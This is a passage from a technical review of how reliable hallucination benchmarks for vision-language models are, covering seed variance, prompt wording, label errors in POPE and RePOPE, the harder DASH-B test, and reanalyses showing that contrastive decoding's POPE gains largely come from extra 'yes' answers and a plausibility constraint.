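| By the model's confidence | 72.8 | 77.1 |
| VAUQ | 72.5 | 77.6 |
| LookBack | 74.0 | 77.6 |

LookBack's lead over VAUQ was 1.6 points in the original run and vanished in the added runs. Its lead over a random choice fell from 3.8 points to 0.9. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, however, its lead over VAUQ rose from 0.3 points in the original run to 0.7 in the added runs.

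The rise of more than six points for randomly chosen captions is too large to be ordinary seed noise. The original test used 1,000 images, and even if each run had drawn 1,000 new ones, the standard error of an F1 averaging about 75 could not be much above 1.4 points. Something else about the LLaVA-1.5 runs probably changed, but it is unclear what.

The published standard deviations also don't show how certain LookBack's lead is. In each run, all the methods choose from the same captions, so their scores rise and fall together. A reader would need the difference between the methods in each run, which Cho and colleagues do not report.

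### Training seeds

Methods that retrain the model have a training seed, unlike most methods that only change decoding or internal activations. Repeating the training takes a lot of compute. Three training runs of Lu and colleagues' method, for example, would occupy eight GPUs for more than a day.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a Qwen model with 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. On the same 1,000 questions, with greedy decoding, the three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The range of 7.7 points was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe that they had measured.

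Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the sampling error of this test at ±3.4 points and call the training variation roughly twice as large. If ±3.4 is a 95% interval, which seems likely, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation between training seeds, 4.4 points, is about 2.5 times that. They had only three runs, too few to estimate this standard deviation precisely, and give a 95% interval for it of 2.3 to 27.7 points.

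The low score of 68.7 also looks more like an occasional training failure than ordinary variation between seeds. That model left out the requested final answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. The length of the models' reasoning changed little between seeds, from 132 to 152 words, so a training seed can have a large effect on one measure and little on another.

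Their formula for the number of training runs per method, at 5% significance and 90% power, is:

runs ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ/Δ)²

If the standard deviation between seeds is 4.4 points, detecting a true difference of 6.3 points takes about 11 runs per method, and detecting a one-point difference takes about 400. If the standard deviation were 0.5, six runs per method would be enough to detect a one-point difference. The 4.4 figure comes from a test of reasoning accuracy in Greek, so it may not apply to POPE or CHAIR. Anyone reporting a one-point gain from training needs at least a rough estimate of the standard deviation between seeds on the benchmark they used.

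### Repeated and rewritten benchmarks

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Measurers*, applied two checks from psychological testing to hallucination benchmarks. They tested 20 checkpoints (saved versions of models) from nine open model families, including LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL. They used GPT-4o as the judge for benchmarks that needed one.

To measure test-retest reliability, they ran each benchmark twice with different random seeds and correlated the two sets of model scores. To measure parallel-forms reliability, they compared the original benchmark with a rewritten version. They reworded captioning prompts and open questions with synonyms, but turned yes-or-no questions into negative ones with the opposite correct answer, such as "Is there no dog in the image?"

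The last column of the table converts the test-retest correlation into the size of the noise. If each score is a model's true score plus independent noise, the expected correlation is:

r = σ_models² / (σ_models² + σ_noise²)

The ratio σ_noise/σ_models is then √((1 − r)/r).

| Benchmark | Test-retest correlation | Parallel-forms correlation | Noise as a share of the spread between models |
|---|---|---|---|
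| POPE | 0.9996 | 0.356 | 2% |
| AMBER, yes-or-no half | 0.9986 | 0.364 | 4% |
| AMBER, captioning half | 0.938 | 0.533 | 26% |
| OpenCHAIR | 0.990 | 0.551 | 10% |
| MMHal-Bench | 0.883 | 0.883 | 36% |
| GAVIE | 0.909 | 0.914 | 32% |
| HQH | 0.998 | 0.986 | 5% |

OpenCHAIR extends CHAIR beyond a fixed list of objects, and GAVIE uses a judge model to score open-ended answers. Yan and colleagues created HQH and also chose the criteria on which it did well.

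Scores from two runs can correlate highly even when the noise is large enough to matter for small gains. Suppose the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and each run adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The correlation between runs is then 100/100.25, or 0.9975. But the difference between two noisy scores has a standard deviation of 0.71 points, so two equally good methods would differ by more than a point about 16% of the time. Among methods whose true scores had a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, the same noise would give a correlation of 0.5.

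POPE scores are more consistent than in this example. If the 20 checkpoints' scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, a correlation of 0.9996 would imply noise of 0.2 points per run. Evaluation seeds are therefore probably not the main reason to doubt a one-point gain on POPE. Seeds are a bigger concern on the benchmarks that use judge models. LLaVA-1.5-13B came first in both GAVIE runs, but only one other model made the top five in both.

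Negating the questions had a much larger effect on POPE. Qwen-VL's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 50.0%, and its yes rate from 32.5% to 2.1%. Negation reverses the correct answers, so Qwen-VL's yes rate would have risen to 67.5% if it had answered both versions consistently. But it answered "no" to almost everything, which gives an accuracy of about 50% when half the correct answers are "no". Otter's accuracy fell from 66.1% to 46.1%, and it continued to answer "yes" to more than three-quarters of the questions.

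These results show that POPE scores depend both on how a model handles the form of the question and on how accurately it recognizes objects in the image. They do not show that POPE is less reliable than MMHal-Bench in general, because negating a question changes it more than swapping in a synonym does. "No" is also an ambiguous reply to "Is there no dog in the image?" A fairer comparison would also include positive rewordings of the POPE questions, such as "Does the image contain a dog?"

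The captioning result is harder to dismiss because the two prompts differed so little. With "Describe the image.", the Flan-T5-XXL version of InstructBLIP wrote 105 words on average and had an AMBER CHAIR of 15.1%. With "Provide a description of the image.", it wrote 10 words and its CHAIR fell to 3.7%. The same change raised Otter's average length from 47 to 63 words and its CHAIR from 10.2% to 12.8%. Rewording a prompt can therefore change CHAIR by far more than the 0.7-point improvement from Jeong and colleagues' method on the same measure, mostly by changing how much the model writes.

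The correlation between scores from two prompts does not reflect a shift that affects every model equally. If a new prompt lowered every model's score by five points, the old and new scores would still have a correlation of 1. But if researchers tested their method with the new prompt and copied the baseline score from an older paper, the difference they reported would include a five-point drop that the method did not cause.

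Yan and colleagues also judged 84% of sampled POPE items valid. They found that automatic scores had a correlation with human ratings of 0.963 for POPE and 0.752 for MMHal-Bench.

### Stable averages with changing answers

A score can also stay almost constant across prompts while many individual answers change. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) call this prompt multiplicity in *Rethinking Hallucinations*. They tested 16 language models on eight text benchmarks with multiple-choice or true-or-false questions. These benchmarks measure factual errors, not faithfulness to an image or document.

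In one study, researchers shuffled the answer options in Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, into 20 orders. For TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, they put the six example questions in the prompt into 50 orders. They measured the share of questions on which a model's answer changed at least once, which they call ambiguity.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy and standard deviation across prompts | Ambiguity |
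|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B-Chat | Med-HALT | 34.8% ± 0.4 | 60.5% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | Med-HALT | 34.6% ± 0.2 | 31.0% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | TruthfulQA | 33.0% ± 1.0 | 21.8% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | TruthfulQA | 39.3% ± 0.8 | 17.1% |

On Med-HALT, the two models have almost the same accuracy, but Llama2-13B-Chat changed its answer on about twice as many questions. Ambiguity can rise but not fall as researchers add prompts, because one different answer in 20 or 50 is enough to count a question as ambiguous. Comparing models on one benchmark is therefore safer than comparing benchmarks with different numbers of prompts.

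Prompt multiplicity also affects mitigation methods. Ganesh and colleagues gave the models retrieved Wikipedia passages, a common way to reduce factual errors. More answers became consistently correct, but some consistent errors became answers that varied with the wording. Paraphrasing a question often changed which passage the system retrieved, so testing only one wording would not have shown how much the benefit depended on the wording.

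The 16 models are small or old by current standards, so these figures may not hold for leading models.

### Combining the sources of variation

Independent sources of variation add as variances, not as standard deviations. Consider a method that trains a model and a baseline that needs no training, both tested on the same questions. An approximate standard error for the gain is:

SE(gain) = √((d − δ²)/n + τ²/J + ω²/P)

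The first term is the paired sampling error from the earlier formula. The standard deviation of the trained model's score across training seeds is τ, and J is the number of training runs. The standard deviation of the gain across prompt wordings is ω, and P is the number of wordings. A new wording that raises or lowers both methods' scores equally doesn't change the gain, so it adds nothing to ω.

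Suppose a trained method has the same 1.5-point gain and 0.58-point sampling error as the earlier POPE example, so the gain is 2.6 standard errors. If τ and ω are both 0.5 points and the researchers used one training run and one prompt, the standard error rises to 0.91 points and the gain is only 1.6 standard errors. Using three training runs and three prompts would reduce the standard error to 0.71 points. Using ten times as many questions, with one run and one prompt, would reduce it only to 0.73 points.

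A hierarchical model estimates these terms together from the individual answers. It uses the method, image, training run and prompt wording to predict whether each answer is correct, and it estimates how much the results vary between images, runs and wordings. It can also let the effect of the method differ between wordings, which corresponds to ω. HiBayES, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute (2025), fits such models to AI evaluation data using Bayesian statistics.

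This approach can handle uneven data, such as five prompts for one training run and two for another, but it cannot make up for missing repetitions. With one training run, the data contain no information about τ, and with three, the estimate still depends heavily on what the researchers assumed about it beforehand.

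## Label errors and scores near the ceiling

More questions, seeds and prompts help only if the benchmark's answer key is right. To check POPE's COCO labels, Neuhaus and Hein had two people re-examine all 500 images and agree on a label for every question: "yes" if the object is visible, "no" if it is not, and "ambiguous" if either answer is defensible.

| POPE's answer | Split | Wrong | Ambiguous |
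|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | All three (same questions) | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| "No" | Random | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| "No" | Popular | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| "No" | Adversarial | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| "No" | Average | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Most of the wrong "yes" labels involve lookalikes, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle or parsley labelled as broccoli. The wrong "no" labels involve objects that are easy to overlook, such as a person behind glass or a strip of carrot in coleslaw. Ambiguous cases usually depend on definitions. For example, COCO's annotators were inconsistent about whether a teddy bear counts as a "bear".

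The corrected benchmark, RePOPE, reverses the incorrect labels and drops the ambiguous questions, which leaves 2,774 questions in the random split, 2,727 in the popular and 2,684 in the adversarial.

### How the rankings changed

Neuhaus and Hein scored 17 open models with both sets of labels. The table shows F1 for seven of them, averaged over the three splits.

| Model | POPE F1 (rank) | RePOPE F1 (rank) | Yes rate on POPE |
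|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1 (1) | 91.3 (10) | 54.0% |
| Ovis2-8B | 90.0 (2) | 94.1 (3) | 45.5% |
| Ovis2-4B | 89.9 (3) | 94.2 (1) | 46.0% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 89.7 (4) | 91.1 (12) | 52.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 89.3 (7) | 89.8 (16) | 52.2% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7 (12) | 94.1 (2) | 43.7% |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 87.4 (14) | 92.9 (4) | 41.2% |

On the original labels, InternVL2.5-26B led the next three models by 0.1 to 0.4 points. Gaps that small are well within sampling error, so some changes in ranking were likely. But the new labels also reversed a larger gap, moving InternVL2.5-78B from 1.4 points behind InternVL2.5-26B to 2.8 points ahead. That is a swing of 4.2 points, with both models' answers unchanged.

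The models that fell in the ranking are those that say "yes" often, and the counts for the random split show why. POPE labels 1,500 questions in that split "yes", but about 140 of them concern an object that is not in the image. InternVL2.5-26B's false positives rose from 60 under the old labels to 111 under the new ones, so it said "yes" to at least 51 of these 140 questions. POPE's labels count those 51 hallucinations as correct. InternVL2.5-78B said "yes" to at most 33 of the 140. Under the old labels it had 254 missed objects, but in at least 185 of these cases the object was absent or ambiguous.

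RePOPE relies on the judgement of two people, and another large relabelling project found a different mix of errors. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) re-annotated the 5,000 images of COCO's 2017 validation set, with at least 11 people judging the class of each object. The new annotations contain 40% more objects than the original ones. Experts who reviewed a sample of 600 images estimated that the original annotations missed 13.1% of visible objects and the new ones missed 6.1%. Only 0.7% of the original objects had the wrong class, whereas RePOPE found wrong "yes" labels to be the main problem.

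Part of the discrepancy comes from what each project counts. POPE counts each kind of object once per image, so fifteen correctly labelled people have the same weight as one mislabelled scooter, and an overlooked sixteenth person has no effect. Penquitt and colleagues' annotators also saw a suggested class for each object, which can bias people towards accepting the suggestion, although the project corrected for this. Neuhaus and Hein's annotators may have been stricter about lookalikes, in which case another pair of annotators would find fewer than 9.3% of the "yes" labels wrong.

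Better labels do not always change how models rank. Penquitt and colleagues found that the ranking of object detectors stayed largely stable after label correction. POPE's ranking is less stable because its top models have very close scores and its label errors mostly go in one direction.

### What wrong labels do to a difference

Suppose first that label errors are random. If a share e of the yes-or-no labels is wrong, regardless of what the models answer, a model with true accuracy a gets credit for its correct answers on the good labels and for its wrong answers on the bad ones:

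measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

Subtracting one model's score from another's cancels the first e, so the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (1 − 2e). POPE's error rate averages 5.5% across "yes" and "no" questions, so a true gain of one point would appear as 0.89 points. Detecting it would take about 26% more questions, or roughly 9,900 instead of the 7,800 calculated earlier for a test on which 10% of answers change.

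Random errors therefore hide small gains but do not, on average, create or reverse them. Errors concentrated in the "yes" labels can do both. Let e₁ be the share of wrong "yes" labels and e₀ the share of wrong "no" labels. Let Δ₁ be the new method's yes rate minus the old method's on the wrong "yes" questions, and Δ₀ the same difference on the wrong "no" questions. When half the labels are "yes":

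measured difference = true difference + e₁Δ₁ − e₀Δ₀

With POPE's error rates, a method that makes the model say "yes" ten percentage points more often on both groups gains about 0.8 points of accuracy (0.093 × 10 − 0.017 × 10) from label errors alone. This is as large as many published gains. A method that makes the model say "yes" ten points less often loses the same amount.

*Beyond Seeing* (2026) reports a result of this second kind. It trained a vision-language model on pairs of better and worse answers and tested three versions on POPE. Precision rose from 89.9% to 90.3–90.7%, recall fell from 79.1% to 78.1–78.3%, and F1 fell from 84.2% to about 83.9%. The paper cautions against ranking the versions on such small differences. If the test used the standard COCO questions, the fall in recall amounts to 12 to 16 answers out of 1,500, and about 350 of those questions have a wrong or ambiguous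 label. F1 on the original labels can't show whether the trained models missed a few more real objects or stopped agreeing with some wrong labels.

Correcting the labels can also increase a published gain. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *SpecLook*, describe a system in which a small model answers first and passes harder questions to a larger one. They scored the same answers against POPE's original labels and RePOPE's corrected ones. On the adversarial split, their system beat an earlier one called SpecEyes by 1.3 points with the original labels. With the corrected labels, the lead was 1.6 points with one choice of larger model and 1.8 with another, so the gain probably didn't come from bad labels. The formula for random errors predicts a lead of about 1.5 points, and dropping the ambiguous questions could account for the rest of the increase.

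In image classification, too, label errors have put one kind of model at a disadvantage. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* relabelled 625 classes of ImageNet, a standard set of photographs sorted by content, and found that corrected labels helped multimodal language models more than the other kinds of model it tested, by up to 10.8%.

### The score of a perfect model

A model that always answered correctly would not score 100% on POPE. Even if it matched the original label on every ambiguous question, it would agree with 90.7% of the "yes" labels and 99.7% of the "no" labels on the random split, for an accuracy of 95.2% and an F1 of 95.0%. Its accuracy would be about 94.1% on the popular split and 94.3% on the adversarial split.

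InternVL2.5-26B already has an accuracy of 94.7% on the random split, half a point below this ceiling, but that gap understates its errors. Its recall is 93.5%, higher than the 90.7% of a perfect model, so it must sometimes say "yes" about objects that are not there. A model can in principle exceed the ceiling by making the same mistakes as COCO's annotators.

The assumption about ambiguous questions is also generous. If a perfect model matched the original label on only half of them, its accuracy on the random split would be 91.4%, and 11 of the 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested would score higher.

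As models improve, label problems make up more of their apparent errors. On POPE, when the small model in Ding and Zhang's system gave a final answer without zooming in, the original labels marked 234 of those answers wrong. RePOPE reverses the label for 137 of the 234 and drops 41 as ambiguous, leaving 56 errors. The count covers all three splits, so one bad "yes" label can be counted three times, but the proportion is still large. The corrected labels raised accuracy across all final answers given without zooming in from 94.0% to 98.0%.

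### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. POPE's random split is most saturated for hallucination itself. Removing all 22 of Ovis2-8B's false "yes" answers and changing nothing else would raise its accuracy by only 0.7 points. For PaliGemma2-3B, which has ten such answers, the gain would be 0.3 points. Any larger gain for these models on this split must come partly from recognising more objects or from matching more of the wrong labels.

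Some of those few errors are mistakes in the labels. In *DASH*, a benchmark described below, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) examined 137 POPE questions to which PaliGemma had answered "yes" and the label was "no". The object was in the image in 25.5% of them and its presence was ambiguous in another 22.6%, so only about half were clear hallucinations. Wrong labels also hid hallucinations. On the random split, the number of false positives almost doubled for most models after relabelling, mainly because objects labelled "yes" were not in the image.

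RePOPE fixes the labels but does little about saturation. Many models still get more than 90% of both the "yes" and the "no" questions right, and the top eight models' F1 scores are within 1.2 points of each other on its random split.

### DASH-B, a harder replacement

Augustin and colleagues built a harder test by searching for photographs that make models hallucinate. Their search, DASH, covers 380 kinds of object and works as follows:

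1. A language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that do not contain the object but might suggest it.
2. An image generator turns each description into a picture. DASH adjusts the picture until a target vision-language model says that the object is present while a separate object detector finds no sign of it.
3. DASH uses the descriptions and the pictures as queries to search a very large collection of web images. It keeps the real images on which the target model says "yes" and the detector finds nothing.
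4. For each image it keeps, it retrieves 50 similar ones and repeats the check, to find out whether the mistake is systematic.

This produced more than 950,000 images, with PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT as targets. Some of the mistakes are hard to anticipate. For example, PaliGemma wrongly identifies a leopard in photographs of beads.

The benchmark, DASH-B, uses a small part of this collection. Augustin and colleagues kept images that also fooled two stronger models, Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2-VL-11B, and chose 70 kinds of object. Two people confirmed that the object was absent from each image, which left 1,341 images, with between 3 and 50 per object. The researchers then added the same number of photographs that do contain the objects, for a total of 2,682 (the paper's figure of 2,642 appears to be a slip).

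| Model | POPE accuracy | DASH-B accuracy | Correct "no" answers on DASH-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 90.6 | 71.7 | 47.2% |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.6 | 77.5 | 57.3% |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 90.7 | 76.2 | 54.8% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 90.8 | 74.1 | 50.3% |
| Ovis2-4B | 90.3 | 64.8 | 31.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 88.7 | 75.1 | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.2 | 86.3 | 77.0% |

The four InternVL2.5 models' scores differ by at most 0.2 points on POPE and by up to 5.8 points on DASH-B. This slightly overstates the contrast, because the POPE scores come from the developers' own report. In Neuhaus and Hein's runs, the same models' POPE accuracies ranged from 87.7% to 89.5%, a spread of 1.8 points. GPT-4o-mini's low POPE score is also misleading, because the model gave valid answers to only 77.5% of the questions.

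DASH-B differs from RePOPE in what it measures, as well as in precision. InternVL2.5-78B hallucinates far less than InternVL2.5-26B on RePOPE but somewhat more on DASH-B, and Ovis2-4B, first on RePOPE, is near the bottom of this table. A model that rarely hallucinates everyday objects in COCO scenes can still hallucinate often on unusual images. DASH-B also has only 70 kinds of object, with about 38 images each. If the correlation between images of the same kind of object were 0.05, the standard error would be 1.7 times as large as the simple formula gives, and the 3.4-point gap between the 26B and 78B models would be about 1.7 standard errors in an unpaired comparison.

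The way the images were chosen creates another problem for mitigation research. Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2-VL-11B fail on every absent-object image by construction, so any change to their answers on those images, even a random one, looks like an improvement. Augustin and colleagues therefore leave both models out of their results. The same problem affects PaliGemma and the two LLaVA-NeXT models to a lesser degree, so a gain on DASH-B is more convincing for a model that had no part in the selection.

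Augustin and colleagues also tried to reduce hallucinations by training PaliGemma on DASH images that were not in the benchmark. This raised its DASH-B accuracy by 11.6 points and lowered its POPE accuracy by 0.8 points. Much of the gain probably arose because the training images came from the same search as the test images, but someone who looked only at POPE would have concluded that the method did nothing useful.

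### Scores of newer models

Papers from 2026 still report POPE scores, mostly for small open models. In Ding and Zhang's tests, Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy was 92.1% on the random split, 89.1% on the popular split and 87.6% on the adversarial split. Their full system reached 93.1%, 90.6% and 89.0% on the same splits, and 96.8%, 94.7% and 93.7% on RePOPE.

*SAVAA* (2026) averages POPE over COCO and two other image datasets, so the ceiling calculated above doesn't apply to its scores. On the random split, unmodified Qwen3-VL-8B had 93.2% accuracy, and none of the four mitigation methods tested improved on it. Three of the four improved InternVL3.5-8B, which started at 91.0%, by 0.3 to 1.4 points. *Mask What Matters* (2026), a paper on contrastive decoding, uses the RePOPE labels for its COCO questions, but RePOPE has no corrections for the other two datasets.

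DASH-B scores for newer models are scarce. Wizwand's *Discriminative Hallucination Detection on DASH* (2026), a page on a website that collects benchmark results, lists 74.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 68.3% for InternVL-3.5-8B and 55.8% for InternVL-3.5-14B. It doesn't specify the version of the test, but the scores are in the range expected for DASH-B. If they are right, this test is far from saturated. Larger models also have trouble with harder questions about objects. *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* tests models on the existence, number, attributes and position of objects across several images, and found failures even in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading models of 2025.

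### Wrong labels in text benchmarks

Labels for text faithfulness have similar problems. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance* (2026), Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues re-examined two sets of news summaries, QAGS-C (235 summaries) and SummEval (1,600), that people had labelled as consistent or inconsistent with the article. These datasets test how well a model detects hallucinations in existing summaries, not how faithfully it writes its own.

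GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged every summary, giving a reason and quoting any unsupported words. At least one model's judgment differed from the original label on 41 summaries in QAGS-C and 242 in SummEval. Two people then independently reviewed all 41 from QAGS-C and the first 100 of the 242 from SummEval. They agreed on 88% and 83% of these, respectively, and then reviewed them together.

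| Dataset | Model | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, revised labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS-C | GPT-5 Mini | 86.0% | 90.2% |
| QAGS-C | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7% | 96.2% |
| SummEval | GPT-5 Mini | 88.7% | about 91.0% |
| SummEval | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.9% | about 90.7% |

The corrections also changed the differences between the models. Gemini's lead on QAGS-C grew from 1.7 to 6.0 points, and GPT-5 Mini's lead on SummEval shrank from 1.8 to 0.3. As on POPE, the corrections went mostly in one direction. The reviewers usually decided that a disputed summary did contain a hallucination, which helped Gemini because it flagged more hallucinations. On QAGS-C, they sided with Gemini in six of the eight cases where only Gemini disagreed with the label, and with GPT-5 Mini in one of the twelve where only GPT-5 Mini did.

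This is weaker evidence than RePOPE. The reviewers were two of the paper's authors, and they saw the models' reasons before deciding, so a persuasive explanation may have swayed them. When they could not agree, the label was settled by a majority vote that included the two models. The revised SummEval figures assume that the 142 unreviewed disagreements would have turned out like the 100 reviewed ones.

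Atasoy and colleagues reviewed only the summaries on which at least one of the two models disagreed with the label. If both models made the same mistake as the original label, the wrong label stayed in the data and their answers counted as correct, so the revised accuracies are probably too high. Neuhaus and Hein avoided this bias by relabelling every image.

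## Contrastive decoding and its gains on POPE

A gain can persist across larger test sets, repeated runs and corrected labels and still have little to do with hallucination. Contrastive decoding is the best-documented example. It raises POPE scores without any training, but two reanalyses found that simpler changes, which use no information about whether the model is hallucinating, often raise the scores as much or more. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, still describes contrastive decoding as effective against object hallucination.

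### How contrastive decoding works

At each step, contrastive decoding runs the model twice: once on the real input and once on an input altered to make hallucination more likely. It then lowers the scores of tokens that the altered input favours. *Contrastive Decoding* (2022) introduced the idea for text, using a strong and a weak language model. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, adapted it to images. For each candidate token y:

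new score(y) = (1 + α) × s(y | v, q) − α × s(y | v′, q)

Here s is the logit (the raw score that the model turns into a probability), v is the image, v′ is the altered image and q is the prompt. The strength α is usually 1. The formula is the same as adding α × (s − s′) to the original score, where s′ is the score with the altered image.

When Leng and colleagues add noise to a photograph of a black banana, "black" becomes less probable and the model shifts towards the usual banana colours, yellow and green. Suppose "yellow" scores 2.0 on both the real and the noisy image, while "black" scores 1.8 on the real image and 0.5 on the noisy one. With α = 1, contrastive decoding leaves "yellow" at 2.0 and raises "black" to 3.1, so the model gives the right colour.

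Three variants differ mainly in how they alter the input:

- **Visual contrastive decoding (VCD)** adds random noise to the image.
- **Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD)**, from *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding* (2024), keeps the image and adds a misleading instruction, such as telling the model that it is a confused object detector.
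- **Self-introspective decoding (SID)**, from *Self-Introspective Decoding* (2024), keeps both image and prompt. After the model's early layers, it discards all but the image tokens that received the least attention.

Subtraction can also promote nonsense, because a token with a low score on the real image may have an even lower one on the altered image. All three methods therefore use an adaptive plausibility constraint, which keeps a token only if

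p(y | v, q) ≥ β × (probability of the most probable token)

The probabilities come from the real input, and β is usually 0.1. The constraint does not use the altered input, so it can work without contrastive decoding.

### The original POPE results

Leng and colleagues compared VCD with plain sampling over five runs. On POPE's random COCO split, VCD raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 83.3% to 87.7%. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.4 points, so noise between runs can't explain the gain.

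In Leng and colleagues' supplement, the gain shrinks to 1.4 points under greedy decoding (from 87.1% to 88.5%). Recall rises from 76.3% to 84.6%, but precision falls from 97.3% to 91.8%. These figures imply that false "yes" answers rose from about 31 to 114 out of 1,500. They nevertheless concluded that VCD reduced hallucination under every decoding rule they tried.

### More "yes" answers under greedy decoding

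Yin and colleagues, in a NeurIPS 2025 paper, repeated the greedy comparison and recorded the yes rate. On the random split, the 1.5-point gain discussed earlier came with a 7.2-point rise in the yes rate. On the adversarial split, accuracy fell by 1.7 points and the yes rate rose from 42.6% to 53.1%.

They also tested two controls designed only to make the model say "yes" more often. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" differ by no more than a set amount. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the published accuracies and yes rates, so they are approximate.

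| Method (LLaVA-1.5-7B, greedy) | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, adversarial | Correct "yes" (of 1,500) | False "yes", random (of 1,500) | False "yes", adversarial (of 1,500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 87.1 | 83.6 | 1,145 | 32 | 135 |
| VCD | 88.6 | 81.9 | 1,275 | 117 | 318 |
| SID | 87.9 | 82.3 | 1,204 | 68 | 234 |
| Prompt control | 87.6 | 83.7 | 1,166 | 39 | 155 |
| Near-tie control | 89.6 | 83.6 | 1,256 | 69 | 248 |

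VCD finds about 130 more of the objects that are present on every split, because the splits share their "yes" questions. Accuracy therefore rises only if VCD adds fewer than about 130 false "yes" answers. It adds 85 on the random split, where accuracy rises, and 183 on the adversarial split, where accuracy falls.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy averaged over the three COCO splits is 85.5% for the unmodified model, 85.6% for VCD, 85.1% for SID, 85.8% for the prompt and 86.8% for the near-tie rule. The near-tie rule also has the higher average on the other two models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Qwen-VL. The prompt beats VCD on the 13B model but not on Qwen-VL. VCD's average gains are larger on these two models, at 1.1 and 1.3 points, so its result on LLaVA-1.5-7B isn't typical of all three.

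Some POPE questions use images from A-OKVQA and GQA instead of COCO. Unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B already answers "yes" more often on these questions than on the COCO ones, so extra "yes" answers should help less. VCD lowered its accuracy on all six A-OKVQA and GQA splits, by 1.4 to 3.3 points. The near-tie rule raised accuracy by 0.4 points on one split, left it unchanged on another and lowered it on the other four.

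Yin and colleagues traced the shift to the noisy image. On yes-or-no questions, noise mostly makes the model miss the object and answer "no", whereas VCD is based on the assumption that noise makes the model hallucinate. On the random split, the model's yes rate on noisy images was only 28.2%, and its false "yes" answers fell from about 32 to 22. Subtracting scores that lean towards "no" pushes the final answer towards "yes".

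The corresponding figures for SID contain an error. They give an accuracy of 79.0% and a yes rate of 23.6% on the altered input. If half the correct answers are "yes", a model that says "yes" 23.6% of the time can't be more than 73.6% accurate. The VCD figures are consistent.

### What the plausibility constraint does under sampling

VCD's gain is much larger when the baseline samples its answers than when it decodes greedily, and part of the difference comes from the plausibility constraint. In an example from Yin and colleagues, a model is asked about a phone that isn't in the image, and it gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Greedy decoding always answers "no", but sampling answers "yes" about one time in eleven. With β = 0.1, the constraint removes any token whose probability is below 9.12%, a tenth of 91.2%, so the model can only answer "no".

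They then used the constraint alone, without altering the input or subtracting, and concluded that the constraint accounts for "nearly all" of contrastive decoding's gains. Their main results, on GQA, support this for ICD and SID but not for VCD.

| Model | Split | VCD's gain over sampling | Gain from the constraint alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Random | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Popular | 1.4 | 1.3 |
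| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Adversarial | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Random | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Popular | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Adversarial | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Qwen-VL | Random | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Qwen-VL | Popular | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Qwen-VL | Adversarial | 2.2 | 1.5 |

The constraint's share of VCD's gain ranges from 52% to 93% and averages about 70%. The paper's text also puts the constraint's effect at about 2.5 points, but no gain in the table is above 1.6. The constraint does beat ICD in all nine comparisons and equals or beats SID in eight.

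On COCO's random split, VCD improves LLaVA-1.5-7B by 4.2 points, of which the constraint alone provides only 1.8. Most of the rest probably comes from extra "yes" answers, since the model answers "yes" 46.4% of the time with VCD and 39.8% with the constraint alone. On the adversarial split, where extra "yes" answers do more harm, the constraint alone gains 1.6 points and VCD only 0.9.

At β = 0.1, the constraint moves sampling only part of the way to greedy search, although Yin and colleagues also describe it as turning one into the other. If "yes" and "no" are the only plausible answers, the constraint removes the less probable one when its probability is below about 9%. When that probability is between 9% and 50%, the model still samples its answer. On COCO's random split, accuracy is 83.6% with sampling, 85.4% with the constraint and 87.1% with greedy decoding, so the constraint closes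 about half the gap.

The subtraction may also close some of the gap. If the model is undecided between "yes" and "no" on the noisy image, the formula with α = 1 doubles the difference between their scores on the real image. The probability of an answer then rises from 70% to about 84%, for example, so sampling picks it more often.

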